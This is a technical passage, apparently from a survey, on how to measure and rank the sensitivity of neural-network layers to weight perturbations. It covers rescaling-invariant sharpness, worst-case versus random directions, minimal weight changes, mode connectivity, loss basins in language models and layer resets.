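so that the noise in each filter has the same norm as the filter itself. They then multiply by a common step size. When they plotted the nine-layer classifier this way, most of the apparent difference between the two batch sizes disappeared.

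*Adaptive sharpness* goes down to the single weight. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define it as

max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with ‖T⁻¹δ‖ ≤ ρ

where T is a diagonal matrix holding the absolute value of each weight. A weight of 10 may therefore move a hundred times as far as a weight of 0.1. The definition covers the whole network, but restricting δ to one layer gives a layer score. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, use a random version as well, in which each weight receives noise with a standard deviation of ρ times its own size. For small ρ the average rise in loss is

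½ρ² Σ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ

where Hᵢᵢ is the curvature along weight i. In the two-weight network, w²H is 0.01 × 100 for w₁ and 100 × 0.01 for w₂, so both are 1.

The matrices of Tsuzuku and colleagues can illustrate what each rule fixes. The input (−1, 4) produces (7, 13) in the hidden layer and (113, 153) at the output. Multiplying the first row of W₁ by ten and dividing the first column of W₂ by ten leaves the output unchanged. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) length of the change in the output when small random noise is added to one layer's weights.

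| Size of the noise | Original, layer 1 | Original, layer 2 | Rescaled, layer 1 | Rescaled, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 on every weight | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 1.01 |
| 1% of the layer's norm | 1.49 | 1.38 | 4.74 | 5.05 |
| 1% of each filter's norm | 1.56 | 1.38 | 1.56 | 5.05 |
| 1% of each weight | 1.77 | 1.43 | 1.77 | 1.43 |

Layer 1 is more sensitive than layer 2 in the original network under all four rules. Rescaling doesn't change what the network computes, but it makes layer 2 the more sensitive layer under the first three rules. Only noise proportional to each weight gives the same ranking before and after rescaling. So even the relative perturbation in the standard direct test can produce a ranking that depends partly on how the weights are scaled.

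Filter normalization cancels unit-wise rescaling in layer 1 but not in layer 2. Rescaling a hidden unit multiplies all its incoming weights by the same number, and the filter's norm changes by the same factor. The unit's outgoing weights are spread over several filters in the next layer, one weight in each, so the norms of those filters don't change in proportion to the weight. Kwon and colleagues list filter-wise scaling among the methods that cancel unit-wise rescaling, but the example shows that it doesn't always. They do rule out scaling by a whole layer's norm, for the same reason that the method in the second row of the table fails.

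### Relative flatness

Another reply multiplies the curvature by the size of the weights, with no noise at all. In *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2019) define two scores for a layer l:

‖W‖² × (largest eigenvalue of H) and ‖W‖² × (trace of H)

where H is the Hessian for that layer's weights only. If the layer's weights grow by a factor λ, ‖W‖² grows by λ² and the curvature shrinks by λ², so the product stays the same. They checked this by multiplying the layers of trained image classifiers by random factors between 5 and 25. Their scores did not move, and the plain Hessian scores did.

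These scores do not survive rescaling of single units, as Petzka and colleagues acknowledge. For that they offer a score for each unit, wᵀHw, where w holds the unit's incoming weights, and then add the scores up or take the largest. The fuller version, in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, by Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), combines every pair of rows s and s′ of the weight matrix:

κ = Σ ⟨wₛ, wₛ′⟩ × trace(Hₛ,ₛ′)

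Here ⟨wₛ, wₛ′⟩ is the dot product of the two rows, and Hₛ,ₛ′ is the part of the Hessian that pairs their weights. The result still depends on the scale of the units that feed the layer. Dividing each incoming signal by its spread over the data, and multiplying the matching weights by the same amount, removes this last dependence.

Relative flatness, κ, is closely related to the direct test. Petzka and colleagues consider changes of the form δWA, where A is a random rotation of the layer's inputs. Such a change has norm δ‖W‖, so it is a relative perturbation of size δ, though not the usual Gaussian one. At a minimum of the loss, if the correct labels stay constant near the training examples, the loss rises on average by δ²κ/(2m), where m is the number of inputs to the layer. Ranking layers by κ alone omits the division by m, so it makes layers with many inputs look more fragile than they would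 in a direct test of this kind.

The simpler score has a similar problem. At a minimum, Gaussian noise raises the loss by ε²‖W‖²T/2n, where n is the number of weights in the layer. If two layers have the same ‖W‖²T but one has a thousand times more weights, noise of the same relative size raises the loss a thousand times more when added to the smaller one. Both scores also rest on the second-order approximation, so they are of little use for large changes or for networks whose gradient is not zero.

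### What remains after rescaling

Noise proportional to each weight never moves a weight of exactly zero, even if changing that weight would greatly affect the loss. Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to each weight's scale, mainly for numerical stability. This lets zero weights move but brings back a little of the scale dependence.

Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that adaptive sharpness also depends on the scale of the network's output scores. Once a classifier gets every training example right, doubling its output weights makes it more confident and lowers both the loss and the adaptive sharpness, without changing its predictions. They correct for this by dividing each example's scores by their standard deviation before computing the loss, a method from Tsuzuku and colleagues. The correction matters most when comparing two networks, because within one network the output scale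 affects every layer's sensitivity score.

Transformers also have symmetries that go beyond rescaling. Andriushchenko and colleagues show that adaptive sharpness handles the simple ones, such as multiplying the query matrix by a number and dividing the key matrix by it. But *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes a much larger family. In each attention head, multiplying the output matrix by any invertible matrix g and the value matrix by its inverse leaves the head's computation unchanged. If g is a rotation, it mixes the weights and changes their individual sizes, so noise proportional to each weight has a different effect before and after the rotation. Noise proportional to the whole layer's norm has the same effect, because a rotation preserves that norm and Gaussian noise has no preferred direction. A rule that handles one symmetry can therefore fail on the other.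 *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites recent work concluding that a meaningful sharpness measure for transformers has to remove the effect of this larger family.

Batch normalization causes a more practical difficulty. A trained network normally uses a mean and variance stored during training, and a perturbation can make those values wrong. In *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes*, Gabdullin (2024) found that with stored statistics, the loss of several image classifiers exploded as he moved away from the trained weights, and no method of scaling the noise prevented this in every case. ResNet's loss behaved normally when the statistics were recomputed. He multiplied the random directions by up to 20, far beyond the sizes in a typical sensitivity test, so the problem may be milder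 in such tests. Anyone who tests a batch-normalized network should still report whether it used stored or recomputed statistics.

### When sensitivity curves cross

Even with a fixed rule for scaling the noise, the ranking can depend on ε. Suppose that perturbing layer A changes the loss by 0.1ε and perturbing layer B changes it by 10ε². This can happen if A's gradient is nonzero and the loss is at a sharply curved minimum with respect to B's weights.

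| ε | Layer A | Layer B | More fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | A |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 | equal |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | B |

If perturbing a layer by size ε changes the loss by aε + bε², the layer's rank depends on a when ε is small and on b when ε is large. Two layers therefore swap order as ε grows if one has the larger a and the other has the larger b.

Accuracy curves can cross as well. Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022), in *Walking Noise*, add noise to the outputs of one layer at a time and fit an S-shaped curve to the accuracy:

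accuracy = a_min + (a_max − a_min) / (1 + e^((σ − μ)/s))

Here σ is the noise strength, a_max the accuracy without noise and a_min the accuracy of guessing. The midpoint μ is the strength at which half of the gain over guessing is gone, and s sets how gradual the fall is. The ranking is by μ. Suppose one layer has μ = 1 and s = 0.1 and another has μ = 1.2 and s = 0.25. The second layer ranks as more robust, but at a noise strength of 0.5 it has already lost 6% of its gain over guessing, while the first has lost less than 1%. The curves cross at about 0.87, so on hardware that is only slightly noisy, the second layer is the more sensitive one.

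Measured examples of such crossings are hard to find. *A Theory of Random Graph Shift in Truncated-Spectrum vRKHS* reports that the first layer was the most sensitive at every size in the graph-network experiment, but the responses were almost linear, and curves proportional to ε cannot cross. A wider range of sizes might have revealed the quadratic terms. In the networks of Maksimov and colleagues, the earliest hidden layer was the most sensitive to noise on its signals, whether the noise was a fixed amount or proportional to the signal.

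The difference between fixed and proportional noise mattered more for Borras and colleagues. In their main example, a small convolutional image classifier with batch normalization, fixed noise affected the first and last trainable layers more than those in between. With proportional noise, most layers, including the first, remained robust even at a strength of 10¹⁰, and only noise in the last ones reduced accuracy to chance. However, these networks were trained with the noise, and they learned to push their signals into two clusters, one near zero and one far from it, which are hard to confuse under proportional noise. A network trained without noise would not have learned this separation.

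### Large and small weights in ResNets

Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, compared equal and proportional changes to weights. By "neuron" they mean a single weight, and they rank weights across the whole network, so their results don't rank layers. They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, sorted all the weights by absolute value and split them into ten groups. Then they changed one group at a time by adding, subtracting, multiplying by or dividing by a constant. For each operation, they found the smallest change that measurably hurt the network when applied to the group of largest weights, then used that change on all ten groups.

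The table shows the accuracy lost on the CIFAR-10 image set, in percentage points. The last column is for a random 10% of the weights.

| Network and change | Largest 10% | Next 10% | Smallest 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, add a constant | 45.18 | 14.70 | 1.27 | 6.33 |
| ResNet-18, multiply | 74.38 | 5.10 | 1.80 | 5.08 |
| ResNet-50, add a constant | 33.75 | 18.86 | 2.71 | 7.55 |
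| ResNet-50, multiply | 66.63 | 3.77 | 3.49 | 3.35 |

The largest weights are the most sensitive whether all weights change by an equal amount or each changes in proportion to its size. With equal changes, the damage declines gradually from group to group. With proportional changes, it drops sharply after the first group, and the remaining groups cause about as much damage as a random selection of weights. Chen and colleagues note that proportional changes are largest for the largest weights by design, and they consider equal changes the fairer comparison.

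The size of the change also mattered in ResNet-18 on Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs with 100 classes instead of CIFAR-10's ten. The smallest 10% of weights caused a steep drop in accuracy at an equal change of 0.04, although small weights otherwise did little harm. This is a threshold rather than a clear crossing of two curves. Another result on the same network looks suspicious because subtracting a constant lowered accuracy by exactly 21.37 points in each of three neighbouring groups but by only 0.47 in the next group. The paper gives no error bars and treats the effects of small weights as unconfirmed.

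The grouping has the same weakness as an absolute ranking of layers. Because ResNets use batch normalization, multiplying a convolutional layer's weights by ten and adjusting the stored statistics to match would leave the predictions exactly the same, but would move many of that layer's weights into the "largest 10%". The test may be partly picking out layers that training left with large weights. Sorting the weights separately within each layer would show how much of the effect remains.

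## How the direction of the perturbation changes the ranking

Two perturbations of the same layer can have the same norm but very different effects. The direct test measures random-direction sensitivity by averaging over random directions. Worst-case sensitivity is the largest rise in loss that any change of a given size can cause, and it matters more when guarding against an attacker who chooses which weights to alter. The two measures can rank the same layers differently.

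### The average and the worst case at a minimum

Suppose the loss is at a minimum and only one layer, with n weights, will change. Let H be the Hessian for that layer's weights alone, as in *Local properties of neural networks through the lens of layer-wise Hessians* (2025). Each eigenvalue λᵢ is the curvature along one direction, and the n directions are at right angles to each other. A perturbation δ of norm r has a component rcᵢ along direction i, and the squares of the cᵢ add up to 1. The loss then rises by

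½ δ·Hδ = ½ r² (λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + … + λₙcₙ²)

which is r²/2 times a weighted average of the curvatures. A random direction favours none of them, so each cᵢ² is 1/n on average, which leads to the earlier formula for noise of equal total norm:

average rise = r² tr(H) / 2n

The worst direction puts all the weight on the largest eigenvalue, λmax:

worst-case rise = r² λmax / 2

The worst case is therefore n λmax / tr(H) times the average. This ratio is 1 if all the curvatures are equal and n if only one direction is curved.

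The ratio of the worst-case to the average loss increase tends to grow with the number of weights because a random direction in a large space is almost at right angles to any particular direction. In a layer of a million weights, a random perturbation's component along the steepest direction is typically about a thousandth of its length, or a millionth when squared. The stable rank, tr(H)/λmax, is a rough count of the directions that are nearly as steep as the steepest. If it is 100, the worst case is 100 times the average in a layer of 10,000 weights and 10,000 times the average in a layer of a million. Because the loss rises with the square of the perturbation's size, random noise in the larger layer would have to be 100 times bigger than the worst perturbation to raise the loss as much.

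The stable rank can differ between layers of one network, so the two rankings can differ too. *Quantizing Looped Transformers* (2026) compares two layers of a transformer using a matrix built from each layer's inputs rather than the Hessian of the loss. By one count, one layer's eigenvalues were spread over about eighteen times as many directions as the other's.

### Two layers that swap places

Suppose two layers have two weights each and both are at a minimum of the loss. The Hessian of the loss has eigenvalues 200 and 2 for layer A, and 120 and 120 for layer B. The perturbation has norm 0.1.

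| | Layer A | Layer B | More fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | ½ × 0.01 × 200 = 1.0 | ½ × 0.01 × 120 = 0.6 | A |
| Random average | 0.01 × 202 / 4 = 0.505 | 0.01 × 240 / 4 = 0.6 | B |

Perturbing layer B raises the loss by 0.6 in every direction. Perturbing layer A raises it by 0.01 to 1.0, depending on the direction. About 44% of random draws would make A look more sensitive than B, so a test with a single draw would often give the worst-case ranking by accident.

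The worst-case and random-average rankings disagree much more when the layers have more weights. For example, layer A could have 1,000 weights with one eigenvalue of 200 and 999 of 2, and layer B could have 1,000 weights with every eigenvalue equal to 120. The worst cases are still 1.0 for A and 0.6 for B, but the random average falls to 0.011 for A and stays at 0.6 for B.

### Away from a minimum

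A nonzero gradient g adds a linear term to the change in loss. This term is largest when the perturbation points along the gradient, and it then equals r‖g‖. For a random direction in a large layer with n weights, its average absolute value is only about 0.8 r‖g‖/√n, or 1/1,250 of the maximum when n is a million. The gap still widens with the number of weights, but in proportion to √n instead of n.

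For very small relative perturbations, a random test that averages absolute changes ranks layers by ‖W‖‖g‖/√n, while a worst-case test ranks them by ‖W‖‖g‖. Layers with many weights therefore move up in the worst-case ranking. The nearly linear responses in the graph-network experiment suggest that its scores mostly reflect ‖W‖‖g‖/√n, so they don't show which of the three layers is most sensitive to a worst-case perturbation.

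Andriushchenko and colleagues define both measures for weights that need not be at a minimum. For the worst case, they find the worst perturbation separately for each batch of m examples and average the resulting increases in loss. This average is at least as high as the increase from the single worst perturbation for all the batches together, so worst-case scores are comparable only when they use the same batch size.

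Large models may also be far from a minimum in terms of curvature. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates the Hessian eigenvalues of an OpenAI language model with 120 billion weights and finds extremely large negative ones on a sample of Wikipedia text. The estimate uses ten iterations on sequences of 64 tokens, and the paper calls it only indicative. If individual layers also have such eigenvalues, positive and negative curvature can cancel in the average over random perturbations but not in the worst case.

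### Searching for the worst direction

For a perturbation of finite size, researchers usually have to search for the worst direction. The search resembles training in reverse, since it changes the perturbation to raise the loss. For one layer with weights W and a size limit of ε‖W‖, it goes as follows:

1. Start from a small random perturbation δ.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at W + δ, for this layer's weights only.
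3. Rescale the gradient to a fixed length and add it to δ.
4. If δ is now longer than ε‖W‖, shrink it to that length.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the δ that gave the highest loss.

The random start is necessary because the gradient is zero at an exact minimum. Near a minimum, the gradient at W + δ is approximately Hδ, so each uphill step stretches the component of δ along direction i in proportion to λᵢ. The component along the steepest direction grows fastest and eventually dominates δ.

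A search for the worst-case perturbation can stop at a local peak, so the loss it reaches is only a lower bound on the worst case. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) reduces this risk by starting from several directions, refining each by gradient ascent and keeping the largest value. A weak search makes a layer look more robust than it is, so ranking layers requires the same search effort for each one.

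For very small perturbations at a minimum, it is enough to find λmax and its direction. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) does this for a whole network by power iteration, which repeatedly replaces a random starting vector v with Hv/‖Hv‖. Hv is the gradient of the dot product of g and v, so it can be computed without the full Hessian. (Similar products also give an estimate of the trace.) In the two-weight layer A, one step from equal components makes the component along the steep direction 100 times as large as the other. However, power iteration converges to the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, so in a model with large negative eigenvalues it may return a direction in which the loss falls.

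A single step along the gradient takes less computation than a full search, but it can give a different answer. In *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, Wen, Ma and Li (2022) compared three training penalties added to the loss, for small perturbations. Among solutions with equally low loss, penalising the worst-case rise favours the smallest λmax, penalising the average rise favours the smallest trace, and penalising the rise along the gradient favours the smallest non-zero eigenvalue. The gradient close to a minimum depends on which way the weights are displaced from the minimum, so it can point along a gently curved direction and miss a steeply curved one.

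*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) gives an idea of how much more a worst-case perturbation can raise the loss than random noise. The experiment used an 18-layer ResNet trained to withstand images altered to fool it. It perturbed all the layers together, limiting the change in each to a fraction γ of that layer's norm. Random noise clearly raised the loss only at γ = 1, where it is as large as the weights. A perturbation found by searching for the largest increase in loss raised it much more at γ = 0.005, a size 200 times smaller. If the increase grew with the square of the size throughout, the worst-case increase would be over 40,000 times the average at the same size, but the quadratic formula is unreliable for noise as large as the weights.

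*Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (2023) uses the same kind of search to score each module of a network, in order to find modules that can be trained further without losing robustness. It perturbs one module at a time, within a fixed multiple of the module's norm, and records the highest loss it can reach on altered images. A low score means that further training in any direction should do little harm, provided that the search was thorough and the weights stay within the limit. A high score is harder to interpret, since ordinary training may never move the weights in the harmful direction.

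### The smallest change that alters an output

Worst-case sensitivity is the largest effect of a change of fixed size. A related measure is the size of the smallest change to one layer that produces a given effect. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derived an exact formula for it. Let z be the input a layer receives for one example and u = Wz its output before the activation function. Suppose the network would give a chosen new answer if u changed by Δu. The weights then have to change by some ΔW for which ΔW z = Δu, and the smallest such matrix has the Frobenius norm

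‖ΔW‖ = ‖Δu‖ / ‖z‖

If the layer's output has to shift by 2 and its input has length 10, the smallest weight change has norm 0.2. A large input to the layer and strong amplification after it make the layer fragile, as in the bound from Tsai and colleagues.

With several examples, the same ΔW has to produce the right shift for each one, including zero shift for those whose answers should stay the same. ΔW may have to be much larger when the examples' inputs to the layer are very similar.

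The formula assumes that the later layers are locally invertible, so that one can work back from the new answer to Δu. Networks with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, can meet this condition. Ordinary ReLU and pooling often do not, and there the method gives only an upper limit on the smallest change. For other networks, Evans and Tanner prove a lower limit:

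‖ΔW‖ ≥ γ / (√2 L)

Here γ is the margin of the example, and L is the fastest rate at which the output scores can change as the layer's weights change. If the activation functions never increase the difference between two inputs, one can set L to ‖z‖ times the spectral norm of the product of all later weight matrices. Tsai and colleagues instead multiply the individual norms of those matrices, which can overstate how much the matrices together amplify a change.

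Evans and Tanner tested the exact formula on a five-layer leaky ReLU network that sorts points in a plane into four classes. For one point, they calculated the smallest change in each layer that would swap the top two classes. They also trained one layer at a time to make the network misclassify the point, while penalizing the size of the change. The last column shows the smallest change that succeeded in any of three runs with different penalties.

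| Layer | Smallest norm by the formula | Smallest successful change from training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 0.198 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 0.151 | 0.264 |
| 4 | 0.104 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.105 | 0.112 |

No successful change was smaller than the formula's value. Training came close to that value in layers 4 and 5 but overshot it in layer 2, ending with a margin of −15, so the last column is a poor ranking of the layers. Layers 4 and 5 are about four times as fragile as layer 1 according to the formula. These are absolute norms, and dividing them by the norms of the layers' weights could change the order. The formula finds the smallest change that produces one particular set of output scores. For the earlier layers, a smaller change might produce a different set that also changes the class.

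Evans and Tanner found a different pattern in a ten-layer network without activation functions, which they retrained one layer at a time to change the label of a single training point. The required weight change was largest in the first layer, dropped sharply in the second, grew gradually with depth and fell again in the last. The lower bound followed a similar curve. According to a linear approximation of the formula, later layers of the language model Phi-2, such as layer 30, were more sensitive than earlier ones. In all three networks the first layer or early layers were robust, but the pattern across the middle layers differed.

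### Moving one layer towards another trained network

Random directions are mostly harmless and worst-case directions are rare, and neither has much to do with the changes that training makes. Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, tested directions that do. They took two trained networks of the same design and moved one layer of the first towards the same layer of the second, keeping all the other layers:

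W(α) = (1 − α) W₁ + α W₂

At α = 0.5 the layer is the average of the two networks' versions, and at α = 1 the first network has the second one's layer. The barrier here is the loss at α = 0.5 minus the average loss of the two original networks.

In one experiment, researchers trained pairs of ResNet-18 image classifiers without normalization layers on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Depending on the pair, the two networks differed in the order of their training data, their initial weights, or the part of the data they trained on. Averaging the two networks' weights in all layers at once produced a barrier every time, but averaging them in any single layer did not. When the researchers averaged progressively larger groups of layers, the middle layers caused the barrier.

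Results for language models were less uniform. A 12-layer GPT-style model trained on Wikipedia text had almost no single-layer barriers, except in some early layers when the initial weights differed and the learning rate was small. When the first and last layers shared weights, the last layer's barrier was as large as the whole network's. Pairs of smaller Pythia models with the same design but different training data had significant barriers in the last layer. In the 70-million-weight pair, the output layer's relative barrier passed 8 late in training, while the attention matrices' barriers stayed far lower.

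To compare these directions with random ones, Adilova and colleagues used three pairs of vision transformers, each pair trained on CIFAR-10 from the same initial weights but with different settings, such as a small or a large learning rate. For each layer and each value of α, they measured the loss after the step towards the other network and after random noise of the same norm, averaged over several draws. Almost every layer could move halfway to the other network without a loss barrier. Beyond that the loss grew, most of all for the early attention and MLP matrices, while random noise of the same norm raised it much less. The loss grew more slowly when the network being moved was the flatter one of the pair.

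The contrast was clearer in ResNet-18. At α = 1, replacing certain layers with the other network's raised the loss, but adding random noise of the same norm to any layer did not. The sensitive layers were the ones that other researchers had found could not be reset to their initial weights without harm. Adilova and colleagues then checked whether the random perturbations were too small by giving each layer noise with a norm equal to the distance between the two whole networks. They still concluded that perturbation size did not explain the increase in loss.

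The comparison with random noise is fair within a layer but not between layers. Two networks usually lie further apart in some layers than in others, so the steps differ in both absolute and relative length. A layer can therefore rank as sensitive because training moved it a long way. Dividing each step by the layer's norm, or comparing layers at equal step lengths, would separate the effect of distance from the layer's sensitivity.

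Adilova and colleagues partly explain this result by proving that, for networks without activation functions and with squared loss, the loss is convex along the path of a single layer, so it never rises above the straight line between its values at the two ends. This limits how fast the loss can grow but doesn't keep it low, because one end of the path is a hybrid network that may work badly. For example, a two-weight network with loss (1 − w₁w₂)² has zero loss at both (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2). Moving w₂ in the first solution halfway to its value in the second gives (2, 1.25) and a loss of 2.25. Moving w₂ in the second solution halfway to its value in the first gives (0.5, 1.25) and a loss of 0.14. Averaging both weights gives (1.25, 1.25) and a loss of 0.32. The same layer can thus be fragile in one solution and robust in another, and changing a single layer can raise the loss more than averaging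 the whole network.

Adilova and colleagues compared three kinds of direction in a smaller experiment. They trained two fully connected networks with three hidden layers on handwritten digits and saved each network's weights 51 times. The 102 saved sets of weights span what they call the training space, and the null space contains every direction at right angles to it. They added noise with a norm between 0.001 and 10 to one layer at a time and measured the loss on test images. Noise in the null space strongly affected every layer. Noise in the training space strongly affected the first layer but barely affected the last. Noise towards the average of the two networks noticeably affected only the first layer.

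This network therefore has three different answers to which layer is fragile. A random direction in a large layer lies almost entirely in the null space, because the training space has at most 102 dimensions. This seems to conflict with the finding that random noise was harmless in the vision transformers and ResNet-18. The difference is probably due to the size of the perturbations, since the digit experiment used fixed norms of up to 10, which may be far larger than the distances between the other networks' layers.

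The ranking also depended on the task. MobileNet, a small image classifier, had different sensitive layers when trained on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Knowing the sensitive layers didn't help in federated learning, where several clients train on their own data and average their networks. With a very uneven split of CIFAR-10, averaging only the sensitive layers gave 94.12% accuracy and averaging only the others gave 94.52%, while local models varied by around 8%.

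### Basins and cliffs in language models

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions in much larger models. They perturbed all the weights together, so their results don't show which layer is fragile. They tested Llama, Qwen and Mistral chat models, each with roughly 7 to 8 billion weights, on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusing harmful requests, and scored each answer as pass or fail.

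For the random direction, they added noise with the same standard deviation to every weight. These are the coding scores of Qwen2.5-7B:

| Noise per weight | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks solved | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

As the noise grows, the scores stay nearly level and then collapse, a shape that Chen and colleagues call a basin. The mathematics score stayed at 0.84 and the general-knowledge score at 0.76 up to a noise of 0.0015. Coding had a narrower basin than general knowledge in Llama and Qwen, and safety had a much narrower basin in Mistral. Basins grew with model size. The 0.5-billion-weight Qwen model had no clear basin, and the 32-billion model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion model's.

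Each plot shows one random direction, but Chen and colleagues report that other random directions gave nearly identical results. They also used a statistical test to conclude, with 99% confidence, that over 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged at a noise scale of 0.01. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the score stayed constant up to 0.001, so the 90% figure needs some caution.

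The shape of the curve depends on the scoring. On a benchmark scored by the probability the model gives to the right answer, the curve was smooth and had no basin. A pass/fail score hides gradual damage until an answer changes, as accuracy does for a classifier. Chen and colleagues argue that this only partly explains the basins, because inside a basin the model often words its solution differently and still reaches the right answer.

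The worst-case test used gradient ascent to search for a direction with the same norm as the random noise. Every model lost every ability at the smallest step tested. The safe distance in the worst direction is therefore shorter than that step, but the test does not measure how short it is.

Directions from fine-tuning (further training on new data) fell in between. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version looked much like a random one. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, gave a narrower basin. Ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples gave a direction along which safety collapsed quickly while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. Similarly, the direction from training on deliberately insecure code had a narrower safety basin than the one from secure code, but their basins for general knowledge were equally wide.

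Chen and colleagues also argue that random noise gives an upper limit on the damage from ordinary fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is meant to improve a model. Their measurements on a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights suggest that this limit does not hold when the weights move the same distance. Random noise of 0.005 per weight raised the model's loss on web text from 3.05 to 3.07. Fine-tuning on C4, another web-text collection, raised it to 3.51 while moving the weights only a hundredth as far, the equivalent of 0.00005 each.

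A version of this model trained with noise added to its weights at every step was much more robust to random noise. With noise of 0.035 per weight, its loss rose by 0.41, compared with 4.36 for the ordinary version. Fine-tuning on C4 also raised its loss less, but the improvement was far smaller. At the largest distance measured, its loss rose by 3.58, compared with 5.48 for the ordinary version.

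## Resetting a whole layer to its starting weights

A reset puts a layer's weights back to the random values they had before training, while every other layer keeps its trained weights. This is a direct test with a very large perturbation, ΔW = W₀ − W, where W₀ is the layer's initial weight matrix and W is its trained one. The researcher chooses neither the size nor the direction of the change, because the initial and trained weights determine both.

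### Two kinds of reset

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, compared two versions of the test. In re-initialization, they restore the layer's starting weights from a copy saved before training. In re-randomization, they draw new weights from the same distribution as the starting weights. They don't retrain the network afterwards.

Fresh random weights are independent of the trained ones, so in a large layer the two matrices are almost at right angles. If both have the same norm, the distance between them is about √2 times that norm. Re-randomization is then a relative perturbation of about 141%, compared with at most 5% in the graph-network experiment. Re-initialization can be a much smaller perturbation, because a layer that moved little in training is still close to its starting weights.

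Zhang and colleagues call a layer ambient if resetting it barely changes the error on test images, and critical if the error clearly rises. They set no numerical threshold, because the two groups were easy to tell apart in their networks. The journal version (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2022) uses "robust" instead of "ambient".

### Fully connected networks, VGG and ResNets

The simplest network had three layers of 256 units and a final classifier, and was trained to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Replacing any one layer's weights with new random values reduced accuracy to chance. Resetting the first layer to its starting weights also greatly reduced accuracy, but resetting any one of the later layers had little effect.

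The difference between the two resets suggests that the rest of the network had adapted to the layer's original random weights, so later layers can still use its output when those weights are restored but not when new random weights replace them. Zhang and colleagues propose that when a network is large for its task, the first layer does most of the learning and the others mainly mix its output at random. Consistent with this, the later layers tolerated being reset to their starting weights better in wider networks. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, which is harder than recognizing digits.

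VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 had more critical layers, again near the input. In ResNets, the critical blocks are spread through the network. A ResNet is divided into stages, between which the image halves in size and the number of channels doubles. The first block of a stage therefore can't use a plain skip connection and uses one with learned weights instead. These first blocks tend to be critical, while later blocks in the same stage tend to be ambient.

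Ambient residual blocks also tolerated re-randomization, unlike the later layers of the digit network. If a block's correction F(x) is small compared with its input x, replacing F's weights with random ones changes the block's output little. The final classifier, which has no skip connection, tolerated a reset to its starting weights but not re-randomization.

The table gives the full network's test error and the average error after re-initializing one block. The average covers every block except the first of each stage, and the number after ± is the standard deviation across blocks.

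| Network | Data | Full network | One block reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-10 | 8.40% | 9.77 ± 1.38% |
| ResNet101 | CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 8.87 ± 0.50% |
| ResNet152 | CIFAR-10 | 8.54% | 8.74 ± 0.39% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54 ± 5.36% |
| ResNet101 | ImageNet | 32.78% | 33.84 ± 2.10% |
| ResNet152 | ImageNet | 31.74% | 32.42 ± 1.55% |

Resetting one block of ResNet152 raises the error on CIFAR-10 by an average of only 0.2 points. However, the averages leave out the blocks most likely to be critical, and a few sensitive blocks change the average less in a deep network. The average covers 46 blocks in ResNet152 and 12 in ResNet50. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the standard deviation is larger than the average rise of 3.8 points, so resetting some blocks must do far more damage than resetting others.

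Zhang and colleagues trained these networks without weight decay or batch normalization, to limit the number of influences on the weights. This made the networks less accurate. With both techniques, ResNet152's error on ImageNet was 22.6%. They repeated the resets on ResNet50 with both techniques and still found a clear division between critical and ambient blocks. Oddly, resetting a layer to its weights from the end of the first epoch often did more harm than resetting it to its starting weights. This may be because the layers had moved further from their starting weights after one epoch than at the end of training, as they did on CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet results don't fit this explanation as well.

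An ambient block can still affect what the network computes. Zhang and colleagues experimented with a ResNet with four stages of four blocks. At every evaluation, they replaced one block in a randomly chosen stage with one of four stored random versions. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell only from 90.08% to 89.64%. On images altered by a weak attack designed to make the network misclassify them, accuracy rose from 8.45% to 62.76%. If the replaced blocks had no influence on the output, the attack would have worked as well as before. Stronger attacks still succeeded, so Zhang and colleagues don't recommend this as a defence.

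### How far the layer moved

In the digit network, Zhang and colleagues found no obvious relation between how far a layer's weights moved in training and whether the layer was critical. They measured the distance from the starting weights both as the root-mean-square change per weight and as the largest change in any single weight.

Other networks gave mixed results. In VGG16, the ambient upper layers had moved less by root-mean-square distance, which matched the pattern. The largest single change did not match it, because some upper layers had a large one and still tolerated the reset. In ResNet50 the relation between distance moved and tolerance to the reset was weak, and with weight decay and batch normalization it was unclear. The claim in the paper's abstract that ambient layers barely change in many cases fits VGG16 better than the digit network.

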